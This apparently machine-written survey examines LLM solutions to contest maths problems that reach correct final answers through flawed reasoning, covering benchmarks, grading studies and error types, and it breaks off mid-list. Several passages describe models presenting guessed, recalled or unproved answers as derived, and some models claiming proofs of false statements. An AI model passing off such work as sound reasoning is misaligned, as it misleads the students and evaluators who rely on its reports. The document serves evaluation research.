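# Checking whether correct answers from language models rest on valid reasoning in competition mathematics

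## What a correct final answer does not show

Developers of large language models commonly test them on problems from mathematics contests. The model writes out a solution, and a program checks only whether the final answer matches the official one. A model can therefore earn full marks with a derivation that contains a wrong step, or with hardly any derivation. Researchers call a solution a false positive if its final answer is correct but its derivation is flawed. Some papers call this a lucky guess, though guessing is only one of the causes.

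Since about 2022, researchers have developed several ways to check the derivation itself. Mathematicians read it, other language models assess it step by step, programs map which steps rely on which, and proof assistants (software that verifies formal proofs) check a formal translation of it. These methods detect different faults, so a solution can pass one check and fail another.

### How an answer-based benchmark works

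This work often uses problems from three contests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifier for the US olympiad, has two sets of 15 problems a year, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Answers in the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the Brown University Math Olympiad (BRUMO) are also short, but they can be fractions or expressions with roots.

MathArena, a benchmark run at ETH Zurich, follows the usual procedure of matching final answers, but with unusual care. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues ask each model to put its final answer in a box so that a program can find it. A parser converts the answer into an expression in SymPy, a computer algebra library, and tests whether it equals the reference answer. A language model makes the same comparison, and a person inspects any disagreements. In August 2026 the maintainers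 replaced the parser with a language model, which agreed with the true label on 99.65% of older responses from one of their research-level benchmarks, as Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues report in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). These checks test only whether two answers are equal. The maintainers also dropped the HMMT 2026 problems that asked for a proof or a construction, because those have no single answer to match.

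Models answer with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. MathArena takes four samples per problem and reports the share whose final answer matches the reference, called final-answer accuracy or Pass@1. A 30-problem contest yields 120 answers. If these are treated as independent trials, a score of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about five percentage points either way.

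Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions has the correct final answer. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who wanted to know how often a model writes a program that passes its tests. One samples n solutions to a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones and computes

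Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

then averages over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the chance that k solutions drawn at random from the n are all wrong. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If one sample in four is correct, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate p = c/n and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k, which here gives 0.44. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average, because an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

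They also observe that Pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. In mathematics the oracle has the answer key, so a lucky guess counts as a success. One random guess at an AIME answer succeeds one time in a thousand, but 256 such guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right answer. If a model has narrowed the answer to ten equally likely candidates, ten guesses succeed 65% of the time. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that false positives inflated Pass@k more than they inflated the score of a single solution picked by a reward model, a model trained to rate solutions.

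### The thinking phase and the solution

A chain of thought is the step-by-step solution a model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 start with a thinking phase, often hidden from the user, in which they try approaches, backtrack and correct themselves. They then write a solution for the user to read.

Dead ends are normal while a model is thinking but are a flaw in its finished solution, so it matters which of the two a researcher checks. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-Math*, check only the solution shown to the user. They accept that a model's search may be messy, but expect it to present a coherent result. Some finished solutions still contain exploration, however, which makes the two hard to separate. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied numbered solutions to physics problems. They decided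 not to count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, but to count any false claim made along the way. Exploratory passages were the largest source of disagreement in their annotators' discussions.

### How a flawed chain reaches the right answer

Wang and colleagues reproduce a response by Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to an AIME problem. In the problem, S_n is the sum of |A ∩ B| over all ordered pairs of equal-sized subsets A and B of {1, …, n}. The task is to write the ratio S_2022/S_2021 in lowest terms as p/q and find the remainder when p + q is divided by 1000. The response has seven headed steps with statements that one can derive a formula, simplify it and calculate the ratio, but no step contains the derivation, simplification or calculation. The final answer, 245, is correct.

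A real solution takes a few lines. Each element lies in both subsets for C(2n−2, n−1) of the pairs, so S_n = n·C(2n−2, n−1), and the ratio is 2022·8082/2021². A reader can't tell from the response whether the model guessed the answer, worked it out internally or remembered it from its training data.

A model may recall the answer to a problem from any published contest. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using the spread of human scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. Using a new contest reduces the risk but does not remove it, since the same researchers found 8 of the AIME 2025 problems, mostly easier ones, online in similar form. The score differences cannot identify which individual solutions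 came from memory.

A model can also reach a correct answer by extending a pattern from small cases without proving that it continues. Suppose the problem is to count the subsets of {1, …, 10} that contain no two consecutive numbers. For {1, …, n} with n from 1 to 4, the counts are 2, 3, 5 and 8. A model that recognises the Fibonacci sequence and continues it gets 144, which is correct, but it has not shown why the pattern holds. The same method fails on a similar problem, which is to find the maximum number of regions formed in a disc by chords joining points on its circumference. For one to five points, the maximum is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubling again would give 32 for six points, but the correct number is 31.

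Errors can also cancel. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for language models, gives a simple example. Jo's book has 210 pages; Jo is on page 90 and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model correctly finds that 120 pages remain, but it subtracts in the wrong order and gets an hourly pace of 60 − 90 = −30 pages. It then drops the minus sign and divides 120 by 30 to get the correct remaining time, 4 hours.

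Sometimes a single error leaves the final answer correct because the question asks for only part of a number, such as its integer part or last digit. One solution that Wang and colleagues examined needed the integer part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but both have integer part 3. In another solution, the model misread a definition and wrote a tower of a few 24s, each the exponent of the one before, instead of a tower of 24 of them. The units digit is 6 in both cases.

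The hardest kind of flaw to spot is an unproved assumption that happens to be true. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, was asked for the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| when f(x) = ax² + bx + c satisfies |f(x)| ≤ 1 for all x between 0 and 1. It assumed that f takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, 1/2 and 1, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. The model checked that this polynomial meets the condition, so 17 is attainable, but it declared 17 the maximum without showing that nothing larger is possible. The missing argument is short. Since a = 2f(0) − 4f(1/2) + 2f(1), b = −3f(0) + 4f(1/2) − f(1) and c = f(0), and |f| is at most 1 at each of these points, |a|, |b| and |c| cannot exceed 8, 8 and 1.

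Wang and colleagues sort flaws into jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. These categories describe the text but do not show how the model reached its answer, as the response that ends in 245 illustrates.

### Five properties of a sound solution

People who call a solution "well reasoned" may mean any of several things:

- Each statement in it is true.
- Each step follows from the problem statement, earlier steps and accepted mathematics. This is step validity.
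- No needed step is missing.
- Some later step uses every step except the final answer. Such a solution is logically closed.
- The written steps are what produced the answer.

A solution can be logically closed and reach a correct answer but still contain an invalid step. An old schoolroom joke simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid, since cancelling the twos in 12/24 would also give 1/4, and 12/24 is 1/2. The solution is still logically closed because the cancellation uses the original fraction and the answer uses the cancellation.

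Suppose someone reduces the fraction correctly but remarks along the way that 64 is a power of two. They then write 16 = 1·16 and 64 = 4·16, divide the top and bottom by 16, and get 1/4. Every step is valid, but the solution is not closed because nothing later uses the remark about powers of two. A test of closure would therefore pass the bogus derivation and fail this sound one, because it checks whether each step is used later rather than whether the step is supported by what came before.

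A correct final answer also does not show that every statement in the solution is true. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in which a model works out how many face masks someone uses in two days. The model multiplies correctly and gets the right answer, 12, but writes that "there are 2 days in a day". A false statement like this may or may not undermine the argument. Of the 24 physics solutions in which Yeadon and colleagues found an error behind a correct answer, only two had a substantive failure in the supporting argument. In the others, the error was in a side claim, was part of an exploratory or later corrected passage, or was a slip that did not change the result.

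A missing step can also be an invalid one. In the solution that arrives at 17, the claim of a maximum is true but does not follow from anything before it, so the fault fits either description. A skipped routine calculation is different, because the next line still follows from accepted mathematics and a competent reader can fill the gap. Wang and colleagues count a leap to the answer without adequate justification as a false positive, while Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a step as false merely because its proof is absent. Under the second rule, the seven empty headings before 245 might well pass. Published rates of flawed solutions are therefore hard to compare without the annotators' instructions.

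The text of a solution cannot show whether the model reached its answer through the written steps. A model could recall that 16/64 is 1/4 and write out the division by 16 afterwards, and the solution would still be valid, closed and complete. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written reasoning need not represent the model's internal process, most of which takes place in the neural network's activations. To investigate whether the answer depends on the steps, researchers have to alter them and see whether the answer changes.

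### Early work on steps and answers

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of two ways to train a model on mathematical text: outcome-based feedback, which rewards the final answer, and process-based feedback, which concerns each step. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution.

One model was trained to imitate human-written solutions, and another was rewarded only for correct answers. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, on 22.3% and 23.5% of problems. When the final answer was correct, the solution still contained a faulty step 11.4% of the time for the first model and 19.8% for the second, though the annotators disagreed so often that the plausible ranges for these two figures overlap. For the team's best model, 3.4% of solutions with correct answers were faulty,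 compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, extended the comparison to MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Reward models trained on judgements of each step outperformed those trained on final answers at every amount of training data tried. Lightman and colleagues identify false positives as the main weakness of final-answer checking, though they acknowledge that MATH arguably exaggerates it. Their public dataset of about 800,000 human labels on individual steps became standard material for process reward models, which score each step of a solution for correctness. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers later work, including automatic labelling of steps and verifiers trained with formal tools.

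Other researchers wanted to evaluate solutions rather than train models, and to do it without a reference solution, since a problem may have many good ones. ROSCOE, from 2022, scores a chain of reasoning by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of the meaning of its text. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier called ReasonEval on the step labels from Lightman's group. It estimates the probabilities that a step is correct and useful, correct but not useful, or wrong. A step's validity score is the sum of the first two probabilities, and its redundancy score is the second. A whole solution gets the lowest validity score and the highest redundancy score among its steps.

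Xia and colleagues tested the scores on 159 solutions with correct final answers, 83 of which contained a faulty step. The best version of ReasonEval reached 90.8 at separating faulty from sound solutions, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while two variants of ROSCOE reached 57.5 and 49.6. Similarity of meaning is evidently a poor guide to whether a step is right. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) applies ReasonEval to shortened solutions of AIME problems.

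### Why it matters

How much this limitation matters to someone reading a leaderboard depends on the model. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT in 2026, and they have retired both contests from their active list. The same model scored 98% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where graders mark the whole proof, so it can evidently write sound arguments at this level as well as find answers. AIME and HMMT are still useful for testing smaller models and new training methods. In those tests, a rise of a few points may reflect better derivations or better guesses, and Xia and colleagues found that higher accuracy on challenging problems did not guarantee better reasoning steps.

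Invalid steps are a bigger problem for students than for a benchmark's maintainers, because students read solutions to learn the steps. A student who learns to simplify 16/64 by cancelling the sixes will get other fractions wrong. Uesato and colleagues point out that a tutoring service can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers, but has no such filter for solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps.

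Developers often generate many solutions, keep those with correct answers and train the next model on them. Wang and colleagues warn that solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning pass this filter, so the model may learn answers without the method behind them. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer also gives a correct guess the same reward as a proof.

Uesato and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers favours sound steps more in mathematics than it would in other fields, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Their reward models, trained only on whether the final answer was right, agreed with human-derived labels of the steps 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77% of the time. They used grade-school problems, however, and warn that the result may not carry over. Their argument is weakest when a model attempts problems beyond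 its ability, which is where Wang and colleagues found false positives to be most common.

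## Having mathematicians read the solutions

The most direct way to find out whether a solution is sound is to have a mathematician read it. Researchers also test automatic checks against human verdicts, so grading mistakes can make a check look better or worse than it is. Reading an olympiad solution properly is laborious and requires contest or graduate training, and the main published studies cover at most a few thousand solutions each.

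### Designing a grading study

Ideally the problems are newer than the models, so that no model can have seen the solutions in training. This keeps the sample small, since a new AIME has 30 problems and a new International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) only six. To get a larger sample, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, used 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023, the pools from which the organisers choose each year's contest. They accept that models may well have trained on these problems, but argue that it made little difference because the models failed on nearly all of them. That argument only works when scores are low, because if most of the solutions had been sound, the graders could not have told a remembered proof from a new one.

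In *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems*, Golladay and Bani Yaghoub (2025) tested language models on 30 problems from a Missouri college competition that, as far as they knew, nobody had used for this purpose before.

Researchers who only want the false positive rate can skip every solution with a wrong answer. Reading solutions takes much longer than generating them, and solutions to the same problem often share a flaw, so for a fixed number of readings, more problems are usually better than more samples per problem. If graders read 100 independent solutions with correct answers and find half of them flawed, the 95% confidence interval extends about ten percentage points either way. Halving that interval takes 400 solutions.

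Graders should not know which model wrote a solution, because they may expect more of some models than of others. Even with the name removed, a grader may recognise a model's layout and phrasing, and rewriting the solution to hide these could change the mathematics. It may also help to hide whether the final answer is correct, because a grader who knows it is correct may read less critically. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, instead gave their annotators the result of the answer check, along with the official solution. An official solution makes reading faster and helps a grader notice a missing case, but it can also lead a grader to mark down a valid method that looks unfamiliar.

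Graders have to distinguish errors from gaps. An error is a false statement or an inference that doesn't follow, while a gap is a missing justification for something true. One IMO problem that Guo and colleagues used is to find all composite numbers n such that, when the divisors of n are listed in increasing order, each one divides the sum of the next two. A model showed that prime powers work and that a product of two different primes does not. It then wrote that "similar contradictions arise" for every other number with more than one prime factor. That is true, but proving it is most of the problem. This solution would pass under a rubric that penalised only false statements. A workable rule is to excuse a gap if a competent reader could fill it in a line or two without a new idea, though graders will still disagree about borderline cases.

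The grading form also needs a category for every outcome. Golladay and Bani Yaghoub list four categories, but they include "incorrect final answer with correct reasoning" twice and omit correct answers with incorrect reasoning, so their study gives no false positive rate.

Finally, two people should grade each solution independently and the researchers should report how often they agree. This doubles the reading, and someone has to settle the disputes. Raw agreement can mislead when flaws are rare. Suppose two graders read 100 solutions, each flags 10 as flawed, and they give the same verdict on 90. That sounds good, but they agree on only 5 of the 15 solutions that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for chance:

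κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader had flagged as many solutions as they did, but picked them at random. In the example, p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Guo and colleagues put each label through three rounds of review by different experts, and Mahdavi and colleagues had a team leader review the evaluators' work. These procedures catch mistakes, but neither team reports how often its graders disagreed.

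### One solution, line by line

Guo and colleagues print a solution that shows what a grader has to look for. In triangle ABC, AC is longer than AB. The line that bisects angle A crosses side BC at D, and a perpendicular dropped from B lands on this line at E. Given AB = 5, BE = 4 and AE = 3, the problem asks for the value of (AC + AB)/(AC − AB) · ED. The correct answer is 3, which is also the model's answer. Its solution has seven steps:

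1. It places A at (0, 0), E at (3, 0) and B at (3, 4), so the bisector lies along the x-axis. This is valid and matches all three given lengths.
2. It writes x for AC and uses the angle bisector theorem to get BD/DC = 5/x. This is valid too.
3. It writes D as a weighted average of B and C. The height of D should be (5c + 4x)/(5 + x), where c is the height of C, but the model enters B's height as 0 instead of 4. Since D lies on the x-axis, it concludes that c = 0. The correct value is −4x/5.
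4. It uses AC = x to place C at (x, 0). This follows from step 3 but makes no geometric sense, because C is now on the bisector of angle A. The correct position is (3x/5, −4x/5).
5. It finds that D is at distance 8x/(5 + x) from A. The algebra is right for the wrong C. The correct distance is 6x/(5 + x).
6. It subtracts AE = 3 and gets ED = 5(x − 3)/(x + 5). Again the algebra is right, but the correct length is 3(x − 5)/(x + 5).
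7. It multiplies by (x + 5)/(x − 5), gets 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), and states that this equals 3 because x > 5. It does not. For x = 10 the expression is 7, and it equals 3 only when x = 0.

With the correct length for ED, the factors containing x cancel and leave 3. In the model's version nothing cancels, so the written steps do not produce the 3.

The annotators classed this as a calculation error in the last step, but the first error is in step 3. The solution fails either way, so the false positive rate stays the same. The error's location matters when researchers use human labels to test whether a judge model can find the first wrong step, because a judge that correctly picked step 3 would be marked wrong. The rubric must also specify how to treat steps 4 to 6, which are mostly correct deductions from a false premise.

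### How often graders find flaws behind correct answers

The false positive rate is the fraction of solutions with correct answers in which the reasoning is flawed. If a model's final-answer accuracy is a and its false positive rate is f, the fraction of all its solutions that reach the correct answer through sound reasoning is a(1 − f).

Guo and colleagues built MathOlympiadEval from 204 problems, of which 58 ask for a proof and 146 for an answer. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with rewards for correct final answers, and averaged about five steps. Mathematics graduate students with contest experience graded them. On the 146 answer problems, the models gave the correct answer 80.1% of the time, but the graders accepted only 39.7% of the solutions. Of the 117 solutions with correct answers, 59 were flawed, a false positive rate of 50.4%.

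The rate varied with the source of the problem. The problems came from the IMO, the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and the olympiad section of the Art of Problem Solving forum. The forum problems came by way of OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset.

| Study | Problems | Correct answers read | Flawed derivations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Art of Problem Solving forum | 52 | 42% |
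| Guo and colleagues | Chinese preliminary contest | 52 | 46% |
| Guo and colleagues | IMO | 13 | 100% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | IMO shortlist | not stated | 86% to 100%, depending on the model |

The introduction to *Right Is Not Enough* describes 57.7% of the sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions as flawed. This appears to be a slip, because in the results 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

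None of the 13 solutions behind the IMO figure was sound, which is compatible with a true share of sound solutions as high as about 25%. Still, Mahdavi and colleagues reached a similar result with different graders. Each of their seven evaluators was a former national olympiad medallist or had, or was studying for, a relevant doctorate. They marked each solution as correct, partially correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct final answer to 63.2% of the problems that had one, but the evaluators marked none of those solutions as correct. They also marked none of the correct-answer solutions from Gemini 2.0 or o1-mini as correct, compared with 12.5% of those from o1 and 14.3% of those from o3-mini.

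These percentages also rest on small numbers, though the paper does not give the counts. For example, 12.5% is one solution in eight, and 14.3% is one in seven. The evaluators evidently did not grade every model on all 455 problems, because they accepted 3.8% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions overall, and no whole number of solutions out of 455 rounds to 3.8%. The study is good evidence that sound solutions to problems at this level were rare in early 2025, but weak evidence about which model wrote more of them.

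A much-quoted lower figure comes from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 2,500 university-level problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. Experts found a correct answer with a flawed derivation in 16.98% of all the responses they annotated, including those with wrong answers. The accuracies reported on the "lucky guess" subset fit a total of 429 responses, which is 16.98% of 2,527, almost the whole benchmark. The false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of correct answers that have flawed derivations, must therefore be higher. If half of the responses had correct answers, it would be 34%.

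The responses were also not a random sample. The PRIME team had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge each response eight times and kept only those that received split verdicts. This removed both obviously sound and obviously bad solutions. The benchmark is useful for its purpose of testing judges on difficult cases, but the 16.98% does not estimate how often models guess correctly in ordinary use.

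PRIME documents its quality control better than the other studies do. Each of its 18 annotators had to score above 80% on a 20-item test in their own discipline. A senior inspector then checked 50 labels from each batch of 300 and sent the whole batch back if more than 10% were problematic. This audit guards against careless work, but a batch with 10% of its labels wrong would still pass about 60% of the time.

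### Whether more sampling helps

A model that fails to find a sound solution at first might find one after many attempts. Wang and colleagues, a different group from the PRIME team, tested this in their study of false positives. They generated up to 256 solutions per problem and used a reward model to select one. Human annotators then read the selected solutions, giving a human-checked accuracy to compare with the usual final-answer accuracy.

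Both measures generally rose as the number of samples increased, but the gap between them remained. The same happened when the researchers used a process reward model to guide the search step by step. Selection can help only if at least one of the candidates is sound and the reward model can identify it.

The human readings also lowered the estimate of how much accuracy could gain from better selection. Final-answer scores showed a large gap between Pass@k and the accuracy of the selected solution, which suggested that the model often generated a correct solution that the reward model failed to select. The gap was considerably smaller when the annotators excluded flawed derivations, so many of the unselected solutions evidently reached the correct answer through invalid reasoning.

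### Why the rates differ

Problem difficulty explains part of the variation in false positive rates. Uesato and colleagues' best model had a rate of 3.4% on grade-school problems, far below any rate in the olympiad studies. Those studies used different models and graders, but in MathOlympiadEval, which kept both the same, the rate also rose with difficulty, from 42% and 46% on the easier sources to 100% on the IMO. Wang and colleagues tested a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, on MATH, AIME and the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH, and found that its false positive rate was higher on the harder sets.

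Harder contests also tend to have answers that are easier to guess than to prove. An AIME answer is usually the result of a calculation, and a model that cannot do the calculation has little basis for a guess. Many IMO problems ask for all functions or all integers with some property, and the answer is often a simple family that a model can find by trying a few cases. Most of the marks are for proving that there are no other solutions. On such problems a model can score well on answers while proving almost nothing, as DeepSeek-R1 did on the shortlist. None of these studies separates the effect of guessable answers from the effect of difficulty, which would require comparing equally difficult problems with different kinds of answer.

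Whether a solution counts as flawed also depends on how strict the reader is. Guo and colleagues count one solution as flawed for the following problem. An intelligence station has four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the problem asks for the probability that it uses A again in week 7. The model writes P_n for the probability that the station uses A in week n, correctly finds that P_{n+1} = (1 − P_n)/3, and works through the weeks to reach 61/243. Every step up to this point is valid, and the answer is correct.

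The model then adds an unnecessary check. It writes the general formula as P_n = 1/4 + (9/4)(−1/3)^n, with the wrong sign before the second term. When it substitutes n = 7, it makes another sign error, which cancels the first, and it gets 61/243 again. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, so their annotators failed the solution. Wang and colleagues let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer, so the solution could reasonably pass under their rule. A count of false positives may therefore include both complete solutions with a faulty check and answers given without any argument.

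False positive rates also vary between models, and larger models do not always have lower rates. On AIME problems, Wang and colleagues found a lower rate for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, than for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They attribute this to the Llama model's more frequent jumps in reasoning and logical errors. However, each model's rate covers only the problems it answered correctly, and these may differ between models. Comparing the models on problems that both answered correctly would avoid this.

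The olympiad studies cover models from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates should not be applied to models from late 2026. They are still relevant to the older models' solutions in training datasets.

### Recurring errors

Guo and colleagues sort flaws into five types, Mahdavi and colleagues into six, and Golladay and Bani Yaghoub into eleven. The lists use different names for the types but overlap heavily.

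Guessing from a restricted set of possibilities is typical of problems with a final answer. One shortlist problem asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The model assumed that f is linear and correctly found the solutions f(n) = 0 and f(n) = 2n + c. It dismissed other functions because they would lead to conditions "difficult to satisfy", without proving that f must be linear. To prove this, set a = 0 and replace b by b + 1, which gives f(0) + 2f(b + 1) = f(f(b + 1)). Setting a = 1 gives f(2) + 2f(b) = f(f(b + 1)). Subtracting shows that f(b + 1) − f(b) is the same for every b, so f is linear. This argument is short, but it is the key idea, and a grader should not treat its absence as a routine omission.

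Even a false assumption can lead to the correct answer. A problem from the Chinese contest gives f(0) = 1008 and two conditions for all real x: f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1) and f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5). It asks for f(2016)/2016. The model assumed that f is quadratic and got 504, which is correct. But f need not be quadratic, since adding a function such as sin(πx/2), which repeats every 4 units, changes neither condition. A sound solution applies the first condition three times to get f(x + 12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x + 5). Together with the second condition, this forces equality each time the first is applied. This fixes the values of f at multiples of 4, including 2016, so the model's quadratic gives the same f(2016) as every other function that meets the conditions.

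Models also propose a method without showing that it works. In another shortlist problem, 2019 people belong to a social network. If A is friends with B and C, who are not friends with each other, an event can make B and C friends and end A's friendships with both. The task is to prove that some sequence of events leaves everyone with at most one friend. The model suggested repeating the event until this happens, and claimed that an event is always possible as long as someone has more than one friend. This is false if three people are all friends with one another and with nobody else. The difficulty is choosing the events so that the network never gets stuck like this.

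Sometimes the model invents a fact. In one problem, n blocks each weigh at least 1 and together weigh 2n, and the model had to prove that for any r from 0 to 2n − 2, some of the blocks have a total weight between r and r + 2. It claimed that the total weights of any two selections are either equal or differ by at least 1. This is false, since blocks of weight 1 and 1.5 differ by only 0.5. Even if it were true, it would not help, because the proof requires an upper bound on the gaps between totals and the claim gives a lower bound. A grader who follows only the general direction of the argument could miss both errors.

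Circular reasoning can be harder to see because it may come after pages of correct algebra. In one problem, three given substitutions leave a polynomial P(x, y, z) unchanged, and the task is to prove that P depends only on the expression x² + y² + z² − xyz. The model verified that the substitutions also leave this expression unchanged, and concluded that P must depend on it alone. The algebra is correct, but the model's conclusion just restates what it was supposed to prove, because two quantities can share a symmetry without one being a function of the other.

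Errors with inequalities are more local. In an IMO problem on functions, the model had p + q ≥ r + y and r ≤ q, where p, q and r stand for expressions in f, and concluded that p ≥ y. This doesn't follow, because p = 1, q = 5, r = 2 and y = 3 satisfy both conditions but not the conclusion. The conclusion would hold if r were at least q. The model still found the correct family of functions, f(x) = k/x.

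The studies disagree about which errors are most common, partly because their categories differ. Guo and colleagues label 59.8% of flawed solutions as logical fallacies and 34.1% as guesses. Their logical category includes any flawed reasoning that the others do not cover, so it is hard to tell from the larger figure what went wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues found that invented facts were the most common error for four of the five models. In their data, proof by example and trial and error were more common on problems with a final answer, while invented facts and unverified proposals were more common on problems without one. This makes sense, because a few examples can reveal an answer, but a proof problem already states its conclusion, so there is no answer to guess.

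### Grading whole proofs

A lucky answer can't solve a proof problem, and mathematicians already have a system for marking proofs. The USA Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, with partial credit for substantial progress. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had people mark models' proofs for the 2025 contest, and the best model scored under 25%. The result describes models from early 2025, some of which were already doing well on answer-only contests. It quickly went out of date, as GPT-5.5's 98% shows.

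The same research group also produced the *Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of several thousand model-written proofs graded by humans. It directly compares final-answer accuracy with proof correctness, and the gap between the two varied considerably across models. Answer accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to rank models by proof quality, even among strong models.

As models moved on to research mathematics, expert grading became harder to sustain. Dekoninck and colleagues chose MathArena's current benchmarks so that nobody has to grade every proof. In one of them, BrokenArXiv, a model has to try to prove a claim that is known to be false. One such claim, from August 2026, is that in some finite non-abelian group of odd order, two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. A judge model then classifies the response as a claimed proof, a proof of a modified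 statement, an admission of failure or a rejection of the claim. Because the original claim is false, any claimed proof of it must contain an error, and the judge does not have to find it.

The method is cheap and reliably catches models that offer proofs of false statements. Unlike a human grader, however, it cannot show whether a model's proof of a true statement is valid, and a model that rejected every claim would presumably score well.

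On the August 2026 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. It also labeled all its incorrect answers as guesses on ArXivMath, MathArena's final-answer benchmark for research mathematics. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the comparison, sometimes claimed to have proofs that were incorrect. When a model labels its guesses, readers get some of the information that an answer check leaves out, but they still have to rely on the model's account of which answers it has proved.

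## Splitting a solution into steps and recording what each one uses

Most automatic checks need a solution split into steps, and many also need a record of what each step uses. This record forms a dependency graph, in which each node is a step's conclusion and each arrow runs from a premise to a step that uses it. A step can use only what comes before it, so the arrows never form a loop.

Models don't usually write their solutions as separate steps with the premises of each one listed. The researcher has to decide how much text counts as one step, whether the facts given in the problem are steps, who records the premises, and what to do with abandoned attempts. These decisions can change a solution's score even though its mathematics stays the same.

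### How much text is one step

*TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation, reports that researchers do not agree on what counts as a step. Most of them split the text at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but blank lines reflect layout rather than logic. A displayed equation may interrupt a sentence, and one paragraph may contain three inferences. *Reasoning Jury* therefore splits only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. The parser in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead looks for words such as "therefore" and "however", and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. In mathematics, merging could hide a short but important line such as "so n is even".

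Poor splits can distort later checks. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models that penalise valid reasoning because the split came at an awkward point.

A language model can split a solution into steps by meaning, but it may place the boundaries differently from one run to the next, and it may alter the text as it copies it. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) prevents such alterations by having a program cut the text at the ends of sentences and lines. The model only decides which of these cuts are step boundaries.

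*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also divides individual sentences. It treats "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" as two nodes, because the first half is a conclusion and the second is a plan.

Zhang and colleagues define a step as a set of premises Γ, one primitive operation f, and the result v = f(Γ). Expanding (x + y)² then takes three steps: write it as (x + y)(x + y), multiply out to get x² + xy + yx + y², and simplify to x² + 2xy + y². Someone still has to decide which operations are primitive. The last step reorders a product and collects like terms, so it could be split in two. Zhang and colleagues also list applying a named lemma as a primitive operation, though the lemma itself could take a page to prove.

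For olympiad proofs, they suggest much larger steps. In one problem from the 2025 IMO, each term of a sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term, and the task is to find every possible first term. Their graph for this problem has nine nodes before the answer, most of them lemmas. The graph makes the plan of the proof easy to see, but it does not show whether the proof of each lemma is sound. For example, if a model finds only the starting values for which the sequence stays constant, the graph shows which lemmas it has missed.

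### The DAG-MATH format

Zhang and colleagues presented the DAG-MATH format at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The model writes its solution as numbered steps, each with three parts:

- The edge is the justification, which explains how the step follows and why it is worth taking.
- The parents are the numbers of the earlier steps that it uses directly.
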